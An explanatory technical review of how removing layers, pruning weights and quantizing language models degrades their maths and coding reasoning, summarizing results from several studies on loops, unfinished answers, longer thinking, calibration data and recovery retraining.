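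To check how common such errors are, Shrestha and colleagues then sampled 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen model and 100 from a version with seven layers removed and some retraining. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the errors by type. The number of answers with faulty logic barely changed, from 67 to 66, while the number with only a calculation error rose from 14 to 23. The researchers take this as evidence that calculation causes a larger share of failures after pruning.

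Equal samples hide how much more often the pruned model fails, though. The original gets about 11% of GSM8K problems wrong and the pruned version about 71%. Scaling the samples to match gives these rough numbers of errors per 1,000 problems:

| Kind of error | Original | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 70 | 470 |
| Calculation only | 15 | 160 |
| Both | 1 | 35 |
| Right answer, but the grader could not extract it | 20 | 40 |

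Calculation errors increased about elevenfold and logic errors nearly sevenfold, but logic errors still account for about two-thirds of the added failures. The samples are small and an AI model labelled the errors, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the increase in logic errors is large enough to show that the shortened model sets problems up wrongly far more often, as well as making more arithmetic mistakes.

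### Brackets in code

Errors do even more damage in code, because one misplaced character can stop a program from running. A pruned model had to write a function that counts how many elements of a list must change for the list to read the same in both directions. Its method was correct, but one line contained `arr[n - 1 - i)`, where a round bracket closes a square one. Python can't run a file with this syntax error, so the answer scores zero.

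Removing layer 23 from Qwen, the layer that matters most for its maths, caused a sharp rise in mismatched brackets. Removing some layers from Mistral instead caused it to format its code blocks incorrectly. The grading program can then mark a correct solution as wrong, so part of Mistral's drop in score may come from formatting errors rather than weaker programming ability.

In a more controlled test, Shrestha and colleagues used 200 Python expressions, each missing only its final closing bracket, which could be round, square or curly. The original Qwen model produced the correct bracket 85% of the time. With seven layers removed, its accuracy fell to 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among the three.

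### Why repetition is not enough

Pruned models often repeat themselves. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether this explains the models' low scores by measuring how often each pruned model repeated four-token sequences. They also used Self-BLEU, which measures how similar pieces of text are to one another.

Degraded text may explain some of the lower scores. Removing layer 2 from Qwen, for example, made its text much more repetitive and also lowered its scores. But in Qwen and Llama, removing layers near the sharpest drops in maths and code scores left the text largely normal. Nepal and colleagues likewise found that Qwen remained mostly fluent without layer 23.

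Removing layer 24 from Mistral made its text far more repetitive but didn't lower its scores. The model gave a valid answer and then kept rambling. Removing a layer can therefore damage a model's fluency without damaging its reasoning, or the reverse.

### Long reasoning with one or two layers missing

GSM8K solutions are short, but reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before answering. These models usually score higher when they can write more or make several attempts, an effect called test-time scaling. Wang and colleagues tested whether this effect persists after layers are removed.

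The researchers used Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 worked reasoning problems. They shortened each with ShortGPT, reverse-order pruning and LaCo, without retraining, then tested the models on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The thinking budget, the number of tokens a model could use for reasoning, ranged from 512 to 8,192. For Qwen3-8B, they also sampled up to 32 answers per problem and checked whether any was right.

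As ShortGPT removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, the model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME score fell sharply after the loss of one layer and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

A model's accuracy and its gain from longer thinking are separate measures. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B largely kept its gains from longer thinking, and on GPQA Diamond it matched or slightly beat the original. Averaged over the three pruning methods, its AIME accuracy rose from 35% with 512 thinking tokens to 45% with 8,192. With two layers removed, accuracy rose from 8% to 15% over the same range. Wang and colleagues describe the scaling as having collapsed with two layers removed, although the longer budget still added 7 points on average, from a very low base.

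The other model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. Removing one layer noticeably reduced its gains from longer thinking. With two layers removed, extra thinking tokens did not improve its scores and sometimes lowered them.

Extra attempts could not close the gap either. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If a model has probability q of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 97% when q is 10% but only 28% when q is 1%. More attempts therefore help a model that narrowly misses much more than one that almost never completes the chain. Wen and colleagues' weight-pruned model narrowly missed, and it nearly matched the original when given ten attempts at a short answer. On AIME, Qwen3-8B with two or more layers missing stayed well behind the original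 even with 32 attempts.

Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, repeated the ShortGPT experiments with the same two models and budgets and found similar damage. They also added AMC23, another set of competition maths problems. Removing one layer takes out only about 3% of a model's weights, yet deleting 10% or 20% of individual weights mostly did not cause this damage, so the number of missing weights can't explain the losses.

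### Loops and lost self-checking

Wang and colleagues found that many shortened models got stuck in loops. They counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least ten times. The table gives the share of answers that looped.

| Model | Layers removed | ShortGPT | Reverse-order | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
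| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| s1.1-7B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| s1.1-7B | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| s1.1-7B | 2 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Loops often began after some correct work. One AIME problem is to find the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then the smallest such n. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B correctly found that p is 17, then repeatedly wrote that 17 divides 83521 − 17. On a MATH-500 problem, it set up the equation correctly but kept returning to whether negative values counted and never decided.

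The LaCo column shows again that loops can't explain all the damage. Qwen3-8B almost never looped after LaCo merged away a layer, yet this version solved only 17% of the AIME problems when tested after very light fine-tuning, which should have changed the models little. In the same tests, the ShortGPT and reverse-order versions, which had looped much more, solved 43% and 57%. Heavier fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops in all the models without restoring their accuracy.

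Wang and colleagues also report that pruning made the text less varied, as measured by Self-BLEU, which scores the similarity between sentences. But across their 12 combinations of model, method and number of layers, similarity rose in six and fell in six. It fell in every reverse-order version, including the one that looped in 97% of its answers, so Self-BLEU seems to miss some obvious repetition.

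The pruned models also checked their work less. After filtering out loops, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, count three kinds of behaviour in s1.1-7B's AIME solutions. The table gives the average counts per solution for ShortGPT.

| Behaviour | Original | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Going back to revise a step | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
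| Setting a subgoal | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The other two methods also reduced all three counts, though by varying amounts. Some of the decline may reflect shorter text, since a solution that turns into a loop has little left to count once the loop is removed. If the effect is real, removing layers both makes each step less reliable and brings the model closer to the formula's assumption that mistakes are never corrected.

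### Changing how the model picks tokens

A model loops when it picks the same tokens again and again, so Wang and colleagues tested whether changing how it picks them would help. They varied three settings on shortened versions of Qwen3-8B. Temperature controls randomness, with 0 always giving the most likely token. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty lowers it further with each appearance. The table shows AIME accuracy with 8,192 thinking tokens, averaged over the three pruning methods.

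| Setting | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 36% | 9% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 48% | 12% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 45% | 15% |
| Temperature 2.0 | 0.4% | 0% |
| No repetition penalty | 48% | 14% |
| Repetition penalty 1.1 | 47% | 11% |
| Repetition penalty 1.5 | 12% | 0% |
| No frequency penalty | 43% | 18% |
| Frequency penalty 0.1 | 16% | 4% |
| Frequency penalty 0.9 | 1% | 0% |

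Moderate randomness worked better than none, but no setting came close to undoing the damage from a second missing layer. The penalties only lowered accuracy. (The rows for temperature 1.0 and for no penalty describe essentially the same set-up, so their differences of up to 5 points give an idea of the noise.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that pruning causes damage that changing the sampling settings cannot fix. The temperature results support this more clearly than the repetition-penalty results do. A correct maths solution has to reuse digits, symbols and variable names, so a penalty on repeated tokens also makes correct steps less likely. Wang and colleagues ran these tests only on pruned models, so the results don't show how much the same penalties would have hurt the original model.

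### A few critical layers or nearly all of them

Nepal and colleagues found that mathematical ability depends on a few critical layers. Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they removed each layer of s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B in turn and tested the resulting models on AIME. Almost every layer mattered, and removing just one often lowered the score substantially.

The models are too similar to explain this, because s1.1-7B descends from the same Qwen2.5-7B that Nepal and colleagues studied. The methods in Wang and colleagues' main experiments never removed the critical layer 23. ShortGPT removed layer 16 first and reverse-order pruning removed layer 26, but both did serious harm.

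The length of the solutions could plausibly explain this difference. Suppose that removing an ordinary layer lowers accuracy per step from 99.5% to 99%. Accuracy on a five-step GSM8K problem would then fall from 98% to 95%, which is hard to notice on a chart. On a solution with 100 necessary steps, it would fall from 61% to 37%. Removing a critical layer lowers accuracy per step so much that even short solutions fail. On this view, GSM8K scores drop noticeably only when the most important layers are removed, while AIME scores also drop when the others are. However, AIME has only 30 problems, which makes it a noisy test of any single layer, and neither group measured accuracy per step in these experiments.

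## What weight pruning and quantization do to reasoning

Weight pruning and quantization keep every layer, so the model still makes every update to a token's vector, but each update is slightly inaccurate. Mild versions, such as storing weights with 4 bits, usually lower the reasoning scores of a model with several billion weights by only a few points. Heavier versions cause uneven losses like those from layer removal, where scores on easy tests change little while scores on competition maths and code fall steeply. Damaged models also often reach the right answer and then keep writing without giving it as their final answer.

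### How one-shot pruning chooses weights

One-shot pruning deletes weights in a single pass, without retraining. The program runs the model on sample text, the calibration data, and records the inputs X that reach each weight matrix W. It then looks for a matrix Ŵ with at most S nonzero weights that minimizes

‖WX − ŴX‖²

so that the matrix's outputs on the sample text change as little as possible.

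WANDA approximates this by scoring each weight as its size times the typical size of its input, then deleting the lowest-scoring weights. A weight of 0.5 with inputs around 0.01 scores 0.005, so it is deleted before a weight of 0.1 with inputs around 2, which scores 0.2. SparseGPT, the other common method, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones.

Pruning can set weights to zero anywhere or in a fixed pattern. The 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four neighbouring weights, which some Nvidia chips can use to run faster. The pattern also forces the pruning method to delete some weights it would otherwise keep.

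### Pruning and 4-bit quantization on the same models

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pruning and quantization on six models in *ACE-Compression*. They either deleted half the weights with SparseGPT or stored each weight in 4 bits with one of three methods. The table gives scores in percent for two Llama models, with GPTQ as the 4-bit method. The IFEval score is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction.

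| Model | Version | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 74.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 73.0 | 80.1 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half the weights deleted, anywhere | 67.5 | 54.4 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half the weights deleted, 2:4 pattern | 39.4 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Original | 83.4 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4-bit | 84.5 | 94.4 | 82.9 |
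| Llama-3.1-70B | Half the weights deleted, anywhere | 80.8 | 90.2 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Half the weights deleted, 2:4 pattern | 71.4 | 61.6 | 52.4 |

The 4-bit versions lost little, and the larger model lost essentially nothing. Pruning did more harm, especially in the 2:4 pattern, which left the 8B model with 53% of its IFEval score but only 14% of its GSM8K score. Pruning without the pattern did less harm even though it deleted the same number of weights, so the damage doesn't depend only on how many weights are deleted.

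However, 4-bit quantization can still lower scores sharply. AWQ, another 4-bit method, cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score from 50.6% to 22.6% on HumanEval and from 59.3% to 45.3% on GSM8K.

Repeated attempts recovered only some of the lost coding ability. After 2:4 pruning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 17% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem, down from 70%. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 38% at least once, compared with 86% for the unpruned model.

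As with FlexiDepth, the choice of answer filter can reverse the conclusion. On GSM8K, 4-bit GPTQ reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 76.0% to 72.3% under lm-eval's flexible filter, but from 33.5% to 16.9% under the strict one. Unstructured pruning of half the weights lowered the flexible score to 70.4% but raised the strict score to 43.7%. With the strict filter alone, pruning would therefore look like an improvement, and quantization would look much more harmful than it does under the flexible filter.

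### Calibration on reasoning traces

One-shot pruning preserves a layer's outputs only on text that resembles the calibration data. This data is usually web text from C4, but a reasoning model spends most of its computation on tokens it has written itself. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, therefore had the unpruned model solve maths or coding problems, writing up to 8,192 tokens for each. They recorded the inputs to every layer for both the problem and the solution, then ran SparseGPT as usual. They call this method reasoning-aware compression (RAC).

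The table shows the effect of removing half the weights. The first three columns of results are for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning its developers trained it on R1's solutions. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems.

| Calibration data | MATH-500 | Time to run MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.6% | 23 min | 37.4% | 63.3% |
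| C4 | 74.4% | 135 min | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Problems only | 81.2% | 116 min | 22.8% | 30.0% |
| Problems and the model's own reasoning | 90.0% | 35 min | 28.3% | 50.0% |

With half its weights removed, Qwen3-8B solves only one of 30 AIME problems when C4 is used to choose which weights to remove, but 15 when better sample text is used. The C4 score alone therefore doesn't show that the model cannot reason with half its weights gone. The choice of data matters less when fewer weights are removed. With 30% removed, even the C4 version of the 7B model scored 90.4% on MATH-500.

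Even with the best calibration, pruning can sharply reduce a small model's accuracy. With half its weights removed, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 90.6% to 64.8% on MATH-500, while Qwen3-14B fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%.

To check the explanation, Lucas and colleagues fed new problems, followed by the original model's solutions, to differently calibrated 7B models and compared the vectors after the last layer with the original's. Calibrating on problems alone kept the vectors slightly closer to the original's on the problem text, but calibrating on reasoning kept them closer throughout the much longer solution. Calibrating on reasoning written by a larger 14B model also worked, though slightly less well (87.6% on MATH-500, compared with 90.0%).

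Reasoning problems can also guide the choice of which weights to prune more directly. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted the answers to reasoning problems. They converted each result to a factor from 1 to 10 and multiplied the size of that head's weights by it. This method preserves the heads whose absence does the most harm, even if their weights are small.

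The results were mixed. With 20% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights deleted, the method scored 70.8% on ARC-Challenge with written reasoning, compared with 43.9% for WANDA and 81.1% for the original model. On GSM8K it scored 65.4%, below WANDA's 72.1%. With half the weights deleted, both methods scored below 2% on GSM8K. Sheth and colleagues blame their method's failure on its treatment of the feed-forward weights. The heads' scores are a poor guide to the importance of those weights, so the method gave them the average factor of their layer. The study used only 128 questions per test, and WANDA's GSM8K score was 12.6 points higher with 20% of the weights deleted than with 10%, so any single comparison from it is weak evidence.

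### Right answers that the model never gives

A pruned reasoning model can fail by reaching a wrong answer or by never finishing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, distinguished between these failures in six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the weights, mostly with SparseGPT calibrated on reasoning traces, and capped each answer at 16,384 tokens.

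The table covers only problems that the original model had solved, all from the harder levels of MATH-500. The first two models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenThinker3 is an open reasoning model.

| Model | Weights deleted | Right | Wrong | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 50% | 91.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 60% | 77.8% | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 50% | 89.2% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
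| DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 60% | 74.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 50% | 79.3% | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 60% | 63.6% | 6.6% | 29.8% |

Raising the share of deleted weights from 50% to 60% hardly changed the share of wrong answers but sharply increased the share of unfinished ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning ability survives and that the models fail to stop. At 60%, about 40% of the two DeepSeek models' unfinished MATH-500 solutions contained the correct answer, which typically appeared after only about 2,000 tokens.

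The other 60% of unfinished solutions never stated the correct answer, so stopping earlier would not have made them correct. The 14B model left 19.8% of its MATH-500 solutions unfinished at this level. Stopping at every correct answer would have raised its score by about 8 points, but pruning had lowered it by 21. The problems a model finishes also tend to be easier, so its accuracy on them overstates its overall ability. On AIME 2025, with 50% of the 7B model's weights deleted, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens cut unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5%. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the extra answers must have been wrong.

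The pruned models could still recognize a good place to stop. Nguyen and colleagues fed them the original model's correct solutions and measured the probability they gave the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the original had stopped reasoning. On MATH-500, the 7B model gave the marker a probability of 99.6% with half its weights deleted and 92.4% with 60% deleted. The probability fell to 4% with 70% deleted, so the stopping signal had largely gone by then.

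When generating their own text, the models repeated themselves, as models with missing layers often do. Nguyen and colleagues called a paragraph cyclic if its eight-word sequences overlapped heavily with those of an earlier paragraph. They started the 7B model partway through AIME problems, at points where the text already contained enough to give the correct answer. In the original model, a cyclic paragraph was followed by another 3% of the time. With 60% of the weights deleted, this rose to 33%, and the chance that a normal paragraph was followed by a cyclic one rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

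The proposed correction nudges the model toward finishing, without retraining. From shared starting points, the researchers sampled continuations that finished and continuations that ran out of tokens. They averaged the internal vectors of each group and took the difference as a direction. While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of this direction, rescaled to the usual size of the layer's vectors, to every token's vector at one layer:

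h' = h + αv

The correction helped consistently but modestly. For DeepSeek-Qwen-14B with half the weights deleted, it raised the average over MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench from 60.2% to 63.9%, compared with 71.9% for the original model. With 60% deleted, the average rose from 44.0% to 47.1%. The correction closed about a third of the gap to the original with half the weights deleted, and about a ninth with 60% deleted. Failure to stop is part of the damage, but lost ability matters more as pruning gets heavier.

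### Similar accuracy with more thinking

Even when a pruned model finishes, it may take much longer. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in the 7B DeepSeek-Qwen model in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*. Their baseline, RAC-S, also calibrates on the model's own reasoning. It removes whole feed-forward neurons, 4,338 of the 18,944 in each layer, which cuts the parameters in the model's layers by 20% and makes the model smaller without special hardware.

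| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, RAC-S | Thinking tokens, original | Thinking tokens, RAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 85.7% | 386 | 799 |
| MATH-500 | 92.9% | 89.8% | 3,274 | 3,780 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 49.5% | 35.5% | 13,550 | 16,909 |

Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. The model's reasoning on the easy GSM8K problems is now twice as long, although GSM8K would look almost unaffected in a table of accuracies. Even though each token takes about 18% less computation to produce, the average GSM8K solution needs roughly 1.7 times as much computation as before. Runaway answers explain little of this increase, because the average length of solutions that finished still rose from 380 to 751 tokens.

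Jing and colleagues grouped MATH-500 problems by how long the original model and slightly altered copies of it had thought about them. Accuracy stayed the same on the half with the shortest thinking and fell by 10.5 points on the fifth with the longest. Thinking became 13% to 20% longer in every group, including those with no loss of accuracy.

Their own method starts by deleting some of the neurons that are more active in long correct solutions than in short correct ones to the same problem. On GSM8K, it cut thinking from 799 tokens to 735 at the same accuracy, still far above the original model's 386, and on AIME it saved almost no tokens.

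A lower token limit can hide the extra time a pruned model needs. Lucas and colleagues tested a 7B model on MATH-500 before and after deleting 40% of its weights. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the pruned model scored 91.2% in 29 minutes, while the original scored 93.6% in 23. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, both took about 10 minutes, and the pruned model scored 89.8% to the original's 90.4%. The accuracy gap shrank mainly because the tighter limit lowered the original's score more.

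### Quantization by bit width, size and difficulty

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Suppose the weights in a group range from −0.7 to 0.8. Four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, 0.1 apart. Three bits allow eight, about 0.21 apart, and two bits allow four, 0.5 apart. Each bit removed therefore at least doubles the largest rounding error, which helps explain why losses can be negligible at 4 bits and severe at 2. After rounding a weight, GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error, while AWQ rescales the weights to protect those that multiply large inputs.

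*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on reasoning models. The table averages scores on six reasoning tests, including AIME, GSM8K and two coding benchmarks, and three general ones (HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU-Pro).

| Model | Version | Reasoning tests | General tests | Change in thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 72.5 | 63.7 | |
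| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit GPTQ | 71.6 | 60.7 | +12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit AWQ | 73.2 | 63.3 | +8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3-bit GPTQ | 67.1 | 61.0 | +49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3-bit AWQ | 45.7 | 60.3 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | Original | 74.8 | 73.0 | |
| Qwen3-30B | 4-bit GPTQ | 74.6 | 73.0 | +4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4-bit AWQ | 74.1 | 71.7 | +14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit GPTQ | 74.7 | 71.3 | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit AWQ | 68.4 | 68.7 | +33% |

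These losses are small at 4 bits, and 4-bit GPTQ lowered the smaller model's scores more on the general tests than on the reasoning tests. With 3-bit AWQ, the same model kept 95% of its general average but 63% of its reasoning average. Its GSM8K score fell only from 94% to 89%, while its AIME score fell from 76.7% to 20.0% and its MBPP score from 92% to 41%. Most tests had 100 questions and AIME had 30, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

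The 276% increase in thinking is also an average. The increase ranges from 34% on GSM8K to 957% on MBPP, where the model went from about 4,700 tokens per problem to nearly 50,000. Even mild increases can cancel the gain in speed. Typical software for 4-bit weights produces tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, yet Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to complete BIG-Bench Hard at 4 bits and 285 seconds at full precision.

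*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of difficulty most clearly. It tested five reasoning models, and this table gives accuracy in percent for four of them before and after 3-bit GPTQ. The first three are Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the last is QwQ-32B.

| Size | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | AIME |
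|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 84.2 → 76.1 | 85.6 → 71.6 | 17.5 → 6.3 | 24.4 → 8.9 |
| 7B | 91.1 → 90.1 | 93.2 → 91.0 | 37.7 → 27.2 | 45.6 → 30.0 |
| 14B | 94.1 → 92.8 | 94.6 → 94.4 | 49.6 → 42.2 | 57.8 → 44.4 |
| 32B | 95.7 → 95.4 | 97.2 → 96.8 | 62.3 → 50.4 | 76.7 → 64.4 |

With 3-bit quantization, the 32B model lost less than half a point on the two easier maths tests but 12 points on each of the two hard ones. So although GSM8K readily shows the damage from missing layers, it is too easy to show what 3-bit quantization does to a strong reasoning model.

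Very small models can lose accuracy even at 4 bits. A benchmark of basic maths, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), found that Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 21.3% to 12.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 73.1% with 8 bits and 72.7% with 4. At 2 bits, larger models are damaged too. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested 2-bit versions of Qwen3 published by others, which scored 1.0% on MATH-500 at 1.7B, 35.2% at 8B and 85.2% at 14B. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit weights caused loops and unfinished reasoning, mildly in Qwen3-32B and much more in Qwen3-8B.

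Bit width alone therefore predicts little. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 76 quantized versions of models from five families, after correcting the scores for guessing. At the same bit width, retention ranged from high to very low depending on model size, quantization method and task type.

Calibration data also matters. When Lian and colleagues applied 3-bit GPTQ to Qwen3-4B, calibrating on the model's own maths reasoning instead of Wikipedia text raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut average thinking from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000. This complicates comparisons between methods. Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on reasoning traces but AWQ on general text, which may explain part of GPTQ's advantage on their smallest model. Calibration is unlikely to be the whole reason, because GPTQ also did better at 3 bits when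 Lian and colleagues used reasoning traces throughout.

### Why quantized models think longer

Quantizing the 1.5B model to 3 bits with AWQ lengthened its average MATH-500 solution from 5,200 tokens to 23,400 and lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%. Lotfi and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers by type. The original model got 72 of the 500 problems wrong, including 19 where it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The quantized model got 265 wrong, including 139 of this type. Other errors also rose, from 53 to 126, so quantization had weakened the model's problem-solving as well.

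The researchers fed both models the same text and compared their next-token probabilities. The largest differences came at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the smallest at mathematical symbols and formatting. The differences correlated strongly (0.92) with the original model's uncertainty. A small disturbance rarely changes a near-certain choice, such as the next digit of a copied number, but it can more easily change whether the model continues its reasoning or starts to question it. Each time the model questions its reasoning, it generates more text in which it can make mistakes.

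As a test, Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 such hesitation words. The quantized model's errors fell from 265 to 194, and the number of correct answers it abandoned fell from 139 to 58. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Unlike the repetition penalties, which only made models with missing layers worse, this penalty does not lower the scores of the digits and symbols that a solution has to reuse.

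The penalty does not undo the effect of quantization, since 194 errors is still far more than 72. It also helped the original model, raising its average over five benchmarks from 48.5% to 50.7%, while the quantized model's average rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, so they are somewhat optimistic.

### Losses in other abilities

Ning and colleagues also tested knowledge, social understanding and role-play. They found that compression usually harms broad abilities less than detailed or context-dependent ones, and that quantization preserves nearly all abilities better than pruning. Most scores fell by different amounts, although they describe compression as redistributing abilities.

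- **Instructions:** Models kept following single instructions better than whole prompts with several. With the 2:4 pattern, Llama-3.1-8B kept 64% of its score on single instructions and 53% on whole prompts. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because one missed instruction fails the whole prompt.
- **Knowledge:** General exam knowledge in Chinese survived better than knowledge about particular characters, and pruning widened the difference.
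- **Social understanding:** The largest losses were in questions about false beliefs, hidden intentions and irony.
- **Role-play:** Pruned models kept 88% of their score for one measure of knowledge about their character, but only 74% for varied expression and 75% for behaving in character.

Automatic measures of text quality can miss such losses. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B chose the true answer on 40% of questions before pruning to the 2:4 pattern and 29% after. Yet a program that compares texts scored the pruned model's written answers as more similar to the reference answers than the original model's.

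Perplexity can also hide the damage from pruning. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) summarizes results from an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, in which models pruned in patterns like 2:4 could lose over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while their perplexity barely rose.

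## How much retraining restores

Developers rarely use a heavily pruned model without first training it further to recover lost ability. This reliably raises benchmark scores, but multiple-choice scores usually recover more than written reasoning does. The average score can therefore look better even though the model still can't solve hard problems.

In *AutoCompress*, Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026) shrank a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model to fit into 4 GiB of graphics memory, then trained the result on 30 billion tokens. Their method averaged 26.67 over eight benchmarks, compared with 20.10 for an adapted older method with the same recovery training. It scored 48% on GSM8K, up from the older method's 34%, and 55% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, up from 44%. The average was a third higher, but the model still had almost no ability in competition maths. On AIME 2025,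 it scored 0.42%, or two correct answers in 480 attempts, compared with 0% for the older method.

### Learning from the original model's answers

Shrestha and colleagues studied what a team with a single 80 GB graphics processor could recover after removing about a quarter of a model's layers. Their method uses self-generated responses. They take the prompts from an instruction dataset, discard the dataset's answers and have the original model write new ones. The pruned model then learns to predict these answers token by token. For an answer y to a prompt x, training minimizes

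loss = −Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where q is the pruned model's probability for each token. If the answers are ordinary samples from the original model's distribution p, the expected loss equals KL(p‖q) plus a constant, so reducing it brings the pruned model closer to the original. Shrestha and colleagues keep wrong answers too, because the aim is to copy the original model, not to improve on it. To save memory, they store the pruned model in 4 bits and train only small added matrices, a technique called QLoRA.

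The table shows retention after the layers were selected using Block Influence and the models were trained on about 90,000 self-generated responses to prompts from Dolci, an open instruction dataset.

| Model | Seven multiple-choice tasks | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average of the four written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% | 63.4% |
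| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% | 46.8% |

Llama did best, but its results range from 103% on WinoGrande to 39% on MBPP+. Mistral's 71.5% on MBPP+ is a modest result because the original model scored only about 13%. Qwen's multiple-choice average also hides a large loss on MMLU, where its score of 0.404 is less than a third as far above guessing as the original's.

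Self-generated responses worked much better than the dataset's own answers. For Llama, they raised average retention on the written tasks from 32.2% to 63.4%. More than half of this gain came from summarization (XSUM), where retention rose from 7% to 75%. Retention rose from 47% to 76% on GSM8K, but only from 31% to 39% on MBPP+.

### Arithmetic and brackets after recovery

The same training restored about half of the lost arithmetic accuracy. On the first-token test of short sums, pruning had cut average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%, and retraining raised it to 51.1%. Shrestha and colleagues also repeated the free-form sums and the missing-bracket test on Qwen after retraining.

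| Test | Original | Pruned | Pruned and retrained | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, first token only | 96% | 37% | 74% | 63% |
| Sum, free-form answer | 80% | 22% | 59% | 64% |
| Closing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% | 21% |

The ability to balance brackets recovered least, and the retrained models still wrote programs with unbalanced brackets and undefined variables. After retraining, Qwen wrote more valid code on HumanEval+, but much of it still gave wrong results.

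### Training on GSM8K itself

General instruction data might contain too little maths, so Shrestha and colleagues tried a more favourable set-up. They had the original model answer every GSM8K training problem eight times, then trained all the pruned model's weights for two passes over the roughly 54,000 resulting examples. They tested the pruned model on separate GSM8K problems.

| Model | Layers removed | After pruning | Best score in training | Original | Training answers that were correct |
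|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
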